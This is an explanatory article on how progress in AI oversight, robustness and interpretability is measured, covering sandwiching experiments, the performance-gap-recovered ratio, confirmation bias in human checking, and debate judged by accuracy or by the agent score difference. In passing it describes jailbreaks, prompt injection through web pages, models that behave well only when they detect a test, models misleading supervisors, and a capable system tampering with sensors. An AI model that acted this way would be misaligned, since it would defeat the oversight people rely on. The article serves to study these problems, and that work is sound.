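# How progress is measured in oversight, robustness and interpretability research

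## What oversight, robustness and interpretability research try to improve

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems themselves go wrong. Most current work concerns general-purpose systems built on large language models, either chatbots or "agents", which developers make by giving the models tools such as a web browser. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, adjust it with human ratings and other feedback, and then test it to find out how it behaves, because they did not program its behaviour line by line. Much safety research therefore consists of measurement, and claims of progress can be no more reliable than the measurements behind them.

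Researchers measure progress in scalable oversight, robustness and interpretability separately. A gain in one area does not amount to a gain in another, and it is not obvious that a gain in any of them makes a disaster less likely.

### Three areas and three failures

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her 75-year-old mother, who has high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, chronic kidney disease and a history of falls, should take the blood thinner warfarin. The irregular heartbeat is a reason to prescribe the drug because it puts her at risk of a stroke, but her kidney disease and falls put her at risk of internal bleeding, which is a reason not to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses a patient like this to illustrate answers that are hard to verify. The daughter lacks the training to check the chatbot's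 answer, and even an experienced doctor would need time and care to do so.

Suppose the developer trains the model on the daughter's verdict. Developers do something similar when they have people rate answers and train the model towards the kind of answer that gets high ratings. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, training rewards persuasion. Oversight research tries to prevent that failure. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor is less capable than the system. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that these methods have to keep working after models reach broadly human-level performance. One proposal has two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human. Another gives the human an AI assistant that criticises the answer.

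*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls a system robust if it continues to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances. Robustness research covers unfamiliar inputs but focuses mostly on hostile ones. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to steal a car, then give the instructions when the user asks for a scene in a novel where an old thief talks an apprentice through the job. A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards in this way is called a *jailbreak*. The attacker may also be someone other than the user, since an agent that reads web pages may follow instructions that a stranger hid there. The damage from a bypassed safeguard is limited when the subject is car theft, but might not be when it is a pathogen.

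A multiple-choice quiz gives an everyday example of why interpretability is useful. Suppose every correct answer so far has been B. A student asks a chatbot for the next answer, and it picks B and writes out a logical argument. The student can't tell from the argument whether the chatbot chose B because of that reasoning or because of the pattern. Casper and colleagues, who mention this same pattern of Bs, point out that models have given logical arguments for answers they actually chose because of a hint.

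Bengio and colleagues define *interpretability* as the degree to which humans can understand the inner workings of a model, including why it generated a particular output. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, examine the numbers that pass through the network as it works (its *activations*) and try to identify which of them represent which concepts. They want to catch models that behave well for a bad reason. For example, a chatbot that answers a quiz by following a pattern does well only until someone shuffles the quiz. A more worrying case is a model that behaves well only because it has detected a test.

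### The number observed and the quantity wanted

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical drug trial to explain what can go wrong when AI researchers compare scores. Researchers in the trial randomly assign patients to standard care or a new treatment. After three years, 40% of the standard-care group and 65% of the new-treatment group are still alive.

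A doctor who reads the trial wants to learn from its result, 65 against 40, what proportion of patients outside the trial would survive on each treatment. Statisticians call the number observed the *estimate* and the quantity the doctor wants the *estimand*. The observed rate *A* = 0.65 is an estimate of α = E[*Y*(3)], where *Y*(3) is 1 for a patient who is alive after three years and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the whole population that the conclusion covers.

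*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when researchers repeat it. If the new-treatment group had 100 patients, the 65% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way (at the usual 95% level), because of chance in who enrolled. With 10,000 patients, the margin would be less than one point. AI researchers also use "reliable" in a different sense, to describe a *system* that does its job consistently.

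*Validity* is the degree to which a measurement reflects what researchers want to measure, and adding patients to a trial does not improve it. If trial staff check survival by telephone and leave out everyone who doesn't answer, they leave out the patients who have died, and the survival rate comes out too high. A trial ten times the size would have a narrower margin of error but the same bias. A comparison can also be invalid even if each figure in it is accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. They remark that no competent medical team would do this, but they think that red teaming (the practice of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses) commonly produces comparisons of this sort.

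Even α does not quite measure whether the new treatment is *better*, which might also depend on side effects, cost, and whether ordinary hospitals can offer it. Survival is a *proxy*, a quantity that researchers measure in place of the one they care about. Proxies can also form chains. A team that cannot wait three years may measure how much tumours shrink in six months, as a proxy for survival, which is itself a proxy for a better treatment. At each step, the proxy can fail to track what it stands for. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, see the same weakness in AI safety tests, where researchers count refusals or score the toxicity of text and then make claims about harm. They note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

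Interpreting the 65% also requires a baseline and a ceiling. A *baseline* is the result of the existing or simplest method, in this case the 40% on standard care. A *ceiling* is the best result that anyone could get in the same set-up. For three-year survival the ceiling is lower than 100% because some patients would have died of something else, so the survival rate of healthy people of the same age is a fairer choice. If that rate is 90%, the new treatment is a large improvement but still well below the ceiling. If the baseline were 63% and the ceiling 66%, the same 65% would be a small improvement with little room for more.

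### Why each area has its own measuring problem

Oversight research aims at cases where nobody can check the answer, but an experiment on such a case would have nothing to grade against. Researchers therefore usually pick questions that some people can answer and give them to people who cannot. In an example that Bowman and colleagues take from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a group of non-clinicians tries to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature at any point. Clinicians then grade the result, and their judgement is treated as the upper limit on how well the group can do.

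The weak point is the inference from the experiment to real oversight. It has some support because the non-experts are in roughly the position everyone may be in later, with a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no straightforward way to be sure that any decision is right. But Bowman and colleagues say that current systems differ in many important ways from the future systems they worry about, some of which might mislead their supervisors on purpose. The ceiling also exists only because the experimenters chose a task that has one, and once a system outperforms the best experts, nobody can mark its answers. A method's success on checkable questions is evidence, perhaps good evidence, about uncheckable ones, but no experiment can yet confirm the inference directly.

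Failures are easier to identify in robustness research, because a person can read a model's output and judge whether it would help someone steal a car, though that judgment can be hard. The difficulty is that attackers adapt. Suppose a developer tests a model on a fixed list of 1,000 jailbreak prompts and it refuses 990 of them. That 99% refusal rate is an average over the list, and attackers can use other prompts. They can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be about 63% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 95% after 300.

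Those figures only show how far an average can be from the worst case. They don't predict what would happen in practice, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which raises their chance of success, but a model may refuse some requests however they are worded. The list of attacks also becomes less useful over time, because developers train their models against known attacks and attackers switch to others. The attacks that matter therefore depend on the defence. Drug trials don't have this problem, because nobody is trying to make the treatment fail.

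Searching harder for bad behaviour helps only up to a point. Casper and colleagues observe that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do. When a search finds nothing, the model may be sound or the search may have been poor, and the result alone does not show which. So robustness researchers try to state a *threat model* (who attacks, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have), and some measure the resources a successful attack takes as well as how often attacks succeed.

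Interpretability researchers with access to a model can record every number inside it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they lack a correct description, in terms that humans understand, of what the model is computing, so if a tool indicates that the model is pursuing some goal, they have no known answer to check that claim against. Casper and colleagues, explaining why alignment research in practice concentrates on behaviour, write that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent "goals" or "values" today's frontier systems have, if they have any.

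In the quiz example, researchers can shuffle the answers and see whether the chatbot still picks B. This works because there are two candidate explanations and an obvious experiment to separate them. When the question is whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation that has not come up yet, nobody has a full list of candidate explanations or an experiment to separate them. It doesn't help that an explanation sounds right, since people find plenty of false explanations convincing.

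Interpretability researchers use indirect measures. They may check how much of a model's activity they can reconstruct from an explanation, or compare an interpretability tool with simpler methods on a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests. They may also have one team plant a hidden goal in a model and another team look for it. This gives them a known answer to check against, but a planted goal may not resemble one that arose on its own.

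### What counts as catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk from AI includes both loss of control of AI systems and misuse that causes mass harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no glossary entry for the whole phrase, but it defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm" and malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. It uses the words "mass harm" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The standard worry is that a model could help a novice make such a weapon.

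Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some other writers define it as lost oversight, and others as AI systems actively undermining human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), even irreversible loss of control scenarios would vary in severity, and not all would end in extinction or catastrophe.

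Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that would all have to hold: AI systems are capable of undermining human control, they have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and they are deployed with the access and opportunity to do so.

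Robustness research most directly addresses misuse, while oversight and interpretability research most directly address the propensities of the systems themselves. These areas overlap, since an attacker can hijack an agent that had no bad propensities, and developers can use interpretability tools to spot malicious users.

The drug trial's researchers could count deaths, but AI researchers have no record of catastrophes from which to compute a rate, and they aim to prevent the events that would create one. The scores they do have often also omit severity, which is half of the definition of risk. Yu and colleagues object that under simple pass-or-fail rates, an attack that extracts a rude limerick can count for as much as one that extracts a recipe for nerve gas. A developer who wants to use such scores to support a claim about catastrophe has to justify each step of the argument in a document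 called a *safety case*.

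## Sandwiching and the share of the expert gap recovered

The medical-advice experiment, in which non-clinicians supervise and clinicians grade, is an example of *sandwiching*, so called because the model is better at the task than one group of people and worse than another. Cotra (2021) proposed such experiments in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* as practice for a time when models outperform everybody.

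### Cotra's proposal

Cotra started from GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained on a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies. She suspected that it could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to write like one of them. She wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get the best advice it could give, and how they could tell when they had it.

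She was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, which no simple rule can score. Go has a clear winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from wins and losses without anyone judging its moves, even though it probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Health advice has no win or loss to learn from, so training has to rely on someone's judgement of the advice.

In one of Cotra's examples, researchers first train a model to write short computer programs, using demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers. They then look for a way for people who cannot program to train the model to the same standard. In another, people fluent in English or French but not both try to produce a translation model as good as the one that bilinguals trained. The non-experts may use almost anything that doesn't contain the experts' knowledge of the task. She suggests giving them AI assistants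 that explain technical terms or summarise papers, splitting a problem among many people, and finding ways to separate the non-experts' good judgements from their mistakes.

In the comments under Cotra's post, one reader worried that the problem would be too easy because a developer could just train the model on a collection of expert medical advice. The ban on expert help rules this out because it works only as long as there are experts who can write the advice. Cotra agreed with another reader that the training process must exclude the experts and any data from them.

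Bowman and colleagues arranged the work into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, check how it behaves and try again until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts examine the model only after that, and compare it with one trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. They end by judging whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

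Sandwiching tests the non-experts' decision to stop as much as the model's final quality. In real use there may be no experts to correct a group that stops too early, so Bowman and colleagues want a technique that lets people get the inner loop right on the first attempt and be justified in believing they have.

Some readers of the post doubted that anyone could manage this. One compared it to a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but knows no law, and hires a lawyer who knows the law but not what she wants. People have had centuries to solve this problem, yet an owner who was also an expert in contract law would still usually get a better contract. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since researchers can easily wipe a model's memory and ask it the same question twenty times, which they can't do with a lawyer. Another reader pointed out that people mostly agree on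 how to judge medical advice but not on how to judge moral questions, so for some tasks there may be no experts whose verdict everyone would accept.

### The first test, in 2022

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through a data-labelling company, Surge AI, and assigned five to each of two tasks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions, largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY is a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading one of the stories ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes, and the participants had five. (One commenter on Cotra's post recommends this trick: take people who could do the task and give them too little time.)

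Each participant answered 100 questions alone, without web search, and a different 100 while chatting with a language model that Anthropic had trained as an assistant. They could reset the chat to clear the model's memory of the conversation and ask again. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Per cent correct | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
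| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

To get the model's best result, the researchers had it write out its reasoning 20 times and kept the version that a second model, trained on human preferences, rated highest. The combined vote pools the participants' answers and gives more weight to confident ones.

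People using the model scored about ten points above the model's best result on both tasks, and 18 and 28 points above their own unaided scores. Because the participants all answered the same 100 questions, a score such as 75.4% has a margin of error of roughly four to eight points, depending on how often they got the same questions wrong. The gains over unaided people are too large for this error to explain. The ten-point lead over the model is less certain on either task alone, but its appearance on both strengthens the evidence.

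This study simplified Cotra's design in two ways. First, participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it. Bowman and colleagues argue that success in this version is nearly as good as success in the full one, because if people can reliably get correct answers out of a model, developers can probably use those answers to train it. Second, the study left out the experts and marked the answers against an existing key, so the expert scores in the table come from elsewhere. The 90% for MMLU is what the test's creators supposed a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY is the best known result for a team of people without a time limit.

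They also dropped one person from each group. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model, so neither was the kind of non-expert the method requires. Dropping them is defensible, but it favours the method, because the method is least likely to help people who know more than the model. Including them would have raised the unaided average from 57% to about 63% on MMLU and from 49% to about 57% on QuALITY.

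Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which is a more serious departure from the design. Bowman and colleagues did this to encourage people to try different ways of questioning the model. It seems to have done little for accuracy, which rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But people who see the answers don't have to work out for themselves whether their method is reliable, and that is the difficulty the inner loop is meant to test.

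There is some evidence that they would have struggled with that. On MMLU, participants' average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, and on average the gap between their confidence and their accuracy doubled. When the combined vote was at the top of the confidence scale, which stood for 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Performance gap recovered

The table has a baseline (people alone), a ceiling (the experts) and a result in between. *Performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance from baseline to ceiling that a method closes:

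performance gap recovered = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A value of 0 means the method added nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. The value is about 0.55 for MMLU, from (75.4 − 57.2) / (90 − 57.2), and about 0.63 for QuALITY, from (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6). By this measure, people with a chatbot closed a little over half of the gap to expert level.

Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI defined the ratio for an experiment without human participants. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, follow the same three steps. They train a small model on correct answers and use its accuracy as the baseline. They then train a large model on the small model's labels for new questions, many of which are wrong, and the large model's accuracy is the result. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers to get the ceiling. The small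 model stands in for the non-expert human, and the large one for an AI system more capable than its supervisor. The hope is that the large model already has much of the ability it needs, so that training on poor labels brings out that ability instead of teaching it the supervisor's mistakes.

The ceiling in this experiment is closer to Cotra's original idea than the one in Bowman and colleagues' table. She wanted to compare a model trained by non-experts with *the same model* trained by experts. The published estimates for MMLU and QuALITY are scores that people got, or might get, by answering the questions themselves, and a model could in principle exceed them regardless of how well anyone supervised it.

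The ratio depends heavily on its two end points, even though it makes results from different tasks look comparable. Nobody measured the 90% for MMLU. If the true figure were 85%, the same experiment would have recovered 0.65 of the gap, and if it were 95%, 0.48. The choice of baseline matters at least as much. The ratio falls to 0.40 for MMLU and 0.37 for QuALITY when it is measured from the model's best result instead of from people alone, and QuALITY is no longer ahead. When the combined vote is compared with a combined vote of unaided people (66% for MMLU and 50% for QuALITY), the ratios are 0.50 and 0.83. Each baseline is legitimate but answers a slightly different question, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret the ratio.

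The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. Lang and colleagues report results on SciQ, a set of science questions, where their large model scores 93.4% after training on correct answers. With a fairly capable small model as supervisor, the baseline is 83.8%. This leaves a gap of 9.6 points, so each point of accuracy changes the ratio by more than 0.10. Their own method reaches 90.6% and the best rival 89.6%, a difference of one point, but as shares of the gap these results are 0.71 and 0.60. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of nearly two points, so chance alone could produce a one-point difference. Errors in the baseline and in the 93.4% score also affect the ratio.

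The recovered share can also be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a large model trained with one method scored 62.2%, below its small supervisor's 64.9%, so the recovered share was −0.11. The same method and pair of models had a recovered share of 0.61 on SciQ. An average over the two tasks would describe neither well. The ratio is undefined if the baseline and ceiling are equal.

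A higher ratio does not necessarily mean a better model. When Lang and colleagues replaced a very weak supervisor with a stronger one on SciQ, the accuracy of a large model given ordinary training on the supervisor's labels rose from 77.9% to 88.1%, but the recovered share fell from 0.46 to 0.45 because the baseline had risen too. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model would care about its accuracy. The ratio is more useful for comparing supervision methods on one task, with one pair of models and a wide gap. Because it is a single number, a research team, or an AI agent doing the research, can also easily try to maximise it.

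### Supervising the model or copying it

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study reported using tactics one would want from a supervisor. On MMLU, they asked about each option separately, resetting the chat in between, and looked for inconsistencies. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation from the story and then checked it.

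Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the data and found that on MMLU, people who exchanged more than one message with the model about a question were significantly less likely to get it right, which doesn't fit this picture very well. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have done well by a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

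To estimate roughly how far that strategy could go, suppose a woman knows the answers to 43 of 100 MMLU questions and guesses the other 57. She will get about 57 right in all, like the unaided participants. If she instead copies the model on the 57 she doesn't know, and the model is right 57.2% of the time, she gets about 33 of them right and finishes with 76. That is almost exactly what people with the model scored, and it is higher than both her unaided score and the model's own, even though she never caught the model in a mistake.

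The calculation favours the copying explanation, because it assumes that the model is as accurate on questions the participant finds hard as on the rest. The finding about longer conversations may also simply reflect that people talk for longer about harder questions. So participants may well have done some real checking, but they could have scored 75.4% without doing so. Once the model knows everything the participant knows, copying its answers no longer gives the improvement that oversight should. QuALITY is better evidence, because a person can verify a quotation from the story in seconds. Recchia and colleagues accept that their explanation does not cover the QuALITY result.

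Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to find out what happens when people know little about the subject themselves. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine (surgery, in the second experiment) and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions each. They gave a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. They also gave participants the tactics that had seemed to work in 2022. Half the participants first read two arguments the model had written, one for each answer, which amounts to a single round of debate.

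Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, a statistically significant difference, so participants would have done better to copy its answer every time. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments appeared to help when the model was wrong, but this result needs to be replicated.

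Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must have missed about 100 of the 576 questions on which the model was right, so they rejected more correct answers than they caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases they may not have caught an error at all, because the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, they drew contradictory statements out of the model or pieced the right answer together from several lines of questioning. Recchia and colleagues point out that a competent deceiver would not contradict itself, and neither would a model with a consistent but mistaken view.

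The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer, again correct 75% of the time, and its supporting argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. One group also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Poor suggestions may explain why the list didn't help, since expert reviewers judged that only about 40% of them would send a non-expert in a useful direction.

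Ten more people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. With so few people, that average could easily be off by eight points, so it doesn't show that the AI was useless. But two of the ten outscored all 106 people who had seen the answers.

Recchia and colleagues blame *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. After reading GPT-4's answer and doing their research, participants were more confident in that answer than before, even when it was wrong. Paying later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not solve the problem. Someone who looks up five claims in an argument and finds that four are true may become more convinced of the conclusion, even though it depends on the fifth. The same could happen to an employee of an AI company who has to check whether a model is safe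 and already knows that its outputs describe it as safe.

Performance gap recovered would not have shown any of this. With a perfect score as the ceiling, participants in the first experiment recovered (71 − 55) / (100 − 55), or 0.36 of the gap, which looks like moderate progress. Someone who copied the model's answers would have recovered 0.44. A sandwiching experiment should therefore report what people would have scored by deferring to the model, and use that score as the baseline. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges, using any oversight protocol, had done better than people who simply read a modern frontier model's honest answer and its argument.

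Wider research on people working with AI has found similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone where people were better than the AI. It tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better, which is the case oversight research is about.

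### Steering a model before it acts

In the experiments so far, people judge an answer that the model has already produced or could produce immediately. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, apply sandwiching to an earlier stage, when a user tells a model what she wants. Someone who asks for a recipe-sharing website has not thought about most of the decisions a professional would make, and cannot inspect the finished code. The researchers have the model first write a requirements document, which is easier to assess than the website.

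Their system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or says she doesn't know or doesn't care. The system summarises her answers and uses them to revise the rest of the tree before continuing.

Zhou and colleagues built 37 test cases from real websites. For each, a language model wrote a detailed requirements document to represent what the user wanted but had not stated. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert user and had access to that document. A third model judged what share of the hidden requirements the finished document satisfied. With GPT-5 as the author, the score was 0.67 for the tree of questions, 0.50 for an ordinary conversation and 0.48 for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which asked the user nothing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lead was much smaller, at 0.62 against 0.60 for the coding agent Claude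 Code.

Zhou and colleagues advertise a 54% improvement, which is the relative gain over ordinary conversation, from 0.359 to 0.554 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's coding tool scored 0.464 with the same model and no conversation, and the gain over that score is 19%. Zhou and colleagues also describe the documents as expert-level, which is hard to reconcile with a best score of 0.67, because that score means a third of what the user wanted was missing.

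Most encouragingly, scores rose as the user answered more questions, including when the user was a real person. But only one real person took part, a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases. The simulated users are a weaker test than they appear, because each could consult a complete statement of its wishes, which real users lack. The experiment is better evidence that structured questions can extract preferences than that they help people supervise work they don't understand.

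Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions. Training it only on how often the simulated user replied "don't care" raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding a reward for matching the hidden document raised the score to 0.559. The second version breaks Cotra's rule because it uses the expert's verdict in training, so only the small gain from the first version counts as oversight.

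### When no expert is better than the model

Sandwiching needs someone who is better at the task than the model, or at least an answer key that the experimenters trust. On exam questions like those in MMLU, the leading models of late 2026 roughly match or exceed the performance expected of experts, so the experts can no longer fill that role. Suppose a model scores 95% alone where experts score 90% and unaided people score 57.2%. A person who copies all of the model's answers will recover 115% of the gap without doing any supervision.

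The method still works with older and smaller models, and much recent research uses them. In experiments that Recchia and colleagues published in 2025, participants worked with models from 2023. The "strong" model that Lang and colleagues used in 2026 has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Such studies do not test whether their results hold for stronger models.

For leading models, the condition holds most clearly where the expert's advantage is information rather than skill. However capable a model becomes, it cannot know what a particular user wants from her website if she hasn't said, so the hidden document in Zhou and colleagues' set-up remains a valid standard. The same is true of facts about a company or a patient that the model has no access to. The condition probably also holds for long, open-ended work such as original research, although specialists often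 disagree about its quality and take a long time to grade it. Burns and colleagues' ratio requires only an answer key, so researchers can keep using it on tasks with checkable answers after models overtake every expert, but those are not the tasks that most need human oversight.

Cotra expected models to eventually surpass the best human experts, and she offered several ideas for what to do then. Her first was that the same tools may keep working. If they had let many different groups match people more skilled than themselves, on many tasks, she saw no particular reason for them to fail when a model went from slightly worse than the best human to slightly better. This is reasonable for a small step but less convincing for a large one, or for a model that behaves well because it has worked out that it is being tested. She concedes that her proposal does not directly address this last problem.

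She also suggested giving AI assistance to both the experts and the non-experts. For example, if a model picks stocks better than any analyst, researchers can give analysts and ordinary people the best available assistants and have each group train a copy of the model. If the assistance works, the trainers' own expertise should no longer matter, and the two copies should behave alike. Disagreement would show that something had gone wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret, since both groups might have picked up the same errors, perhaps from the same assistant.

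Cotra also suggested waiting for the results. After a year, for example, everyone can see which stocks went up, so researchers can compare a model trained on people's judgements with one trained on what happened. The second model provides a ceiling without experts, though only for tasks whose results become clear in a reasonable time. She thought this approach useful for research but frightening to rely on for long, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to see how things turned out.

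## Judge accuracy and the reward for telling the truth

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to rely on one system's word. The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for the flaw. Most experiments test this by counting how often the judge picks the right answer. A newer approach measures how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth.

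### From a question to a judge accuracy

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from QuALITY, the short-story questions that Bowman and colleagues had given to people with too little time to read the stories. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and gave each to a copy of the same model to defend. The debaters could see the story, but the judge could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, in at most 150 words a turn, and could quote passages, which a program checked against the text. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer. *Judge accuracy* is the share of questions the judge answers correctly.

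The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may question it. They ran each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the wrong one, and averaged the results.

| Per cent correct | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
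| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Judge who can read the story | 92.5 | at least 89 |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Judge accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. This result may matter more than those in the table, because future systems will presumably be more persuasive than the models of 2024.

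*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters to win. The fully trained model won 67% of its rounds against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version it started from, and its judge also became more accurate.

### Compared with what?

The 76% in the table means little until someone chooses a baseline, and there are at least three to choose from.

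The obvious baseline for debate is a judge working alone, who has read none of the story. The judge of a debate has read several quotations from it, so some of the 28-point gain probably comes from the quotations. Relevant passages without any arguments might also have helped.

The consultancy in the table is *random consultancy*, because in effect a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends. A judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%, and the AI judges barely did better, at 54%. A 22-point improvement on this low baseline is still useful, because it shows that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear one side that is wrong half the time.

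In *open consultancy*, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer this baseline because it doesn't handicap the consultant by making it argue for an answer it would not endorse. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of how open consultancy might have done on the story questions. An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% of them right. A consultant of similar ability would probably choose the right answer about as often, so a judge who always accepted its answer would score about 92%.

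Whether debate counts as working therefore depends on the baseline. The same debate result is 28 points better than the judge alone, 22 points better than random consultancy, and perhaps 16 points worse than blind trust in an honest consultant.

Hiding the story from the judge also affects how much debate helps. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge can see everything the debaters can. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, the gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks. This is what one would expect if much of the gain on the story questions came from debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacked.

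### The agent score difference

Blind trust does well in that comparison only because today's models mostly tell the truth. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use this to object to judge accuracy as a measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school word problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who trusted it would therefore be more than 90% accurate without any oversight, but would also believe a later model that lied.

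They propose to measure the incentive instead. Suppose an AI system receives, as its reward, the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the answer it argued for. Let *t* be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the system argue for it. Let *f* be the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the system argue for *that*. The *agent score difference* is the extra reward for honesty:

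agent score difference = log *t* − log *f*

The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' example, the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the system's answer when the system is truthful and 0.6 when it is lying. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 in natural logarithms. This judge is gullible because it favours the system's answer in both cases, so its accuracy in random consultancy would be 50%. But the system still gets a higher reward for honesty than for lying, so training on the judge's verdicts would push it towards honesty.

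OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1 = 0 because the judge gives probability 1 to whichever answer it is given. This score is appropriate, since the protocol rewards the system no more for a true answer than for a false one.

The measure can also be calculated for a judge working alone, which gives a baseline. If the judge ignores the system and is 70% sure of the true answer, *f* is 0.3, and the difference is log 0.7 − log 0.3, or about 0.85. A judge who listens to the system can produce a smaller difference than this, so listening can weaken the incentive to tell the truth. In a debate where identical debaters speak at the same time, the transcript is the same whichever side the system under study takes. This means *f* is again 1 − *t*, and the agent score difference carries the same information as the judge's own score. Judge accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to measure such a debate, but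 the objection does undermine the comparison with consultancy.

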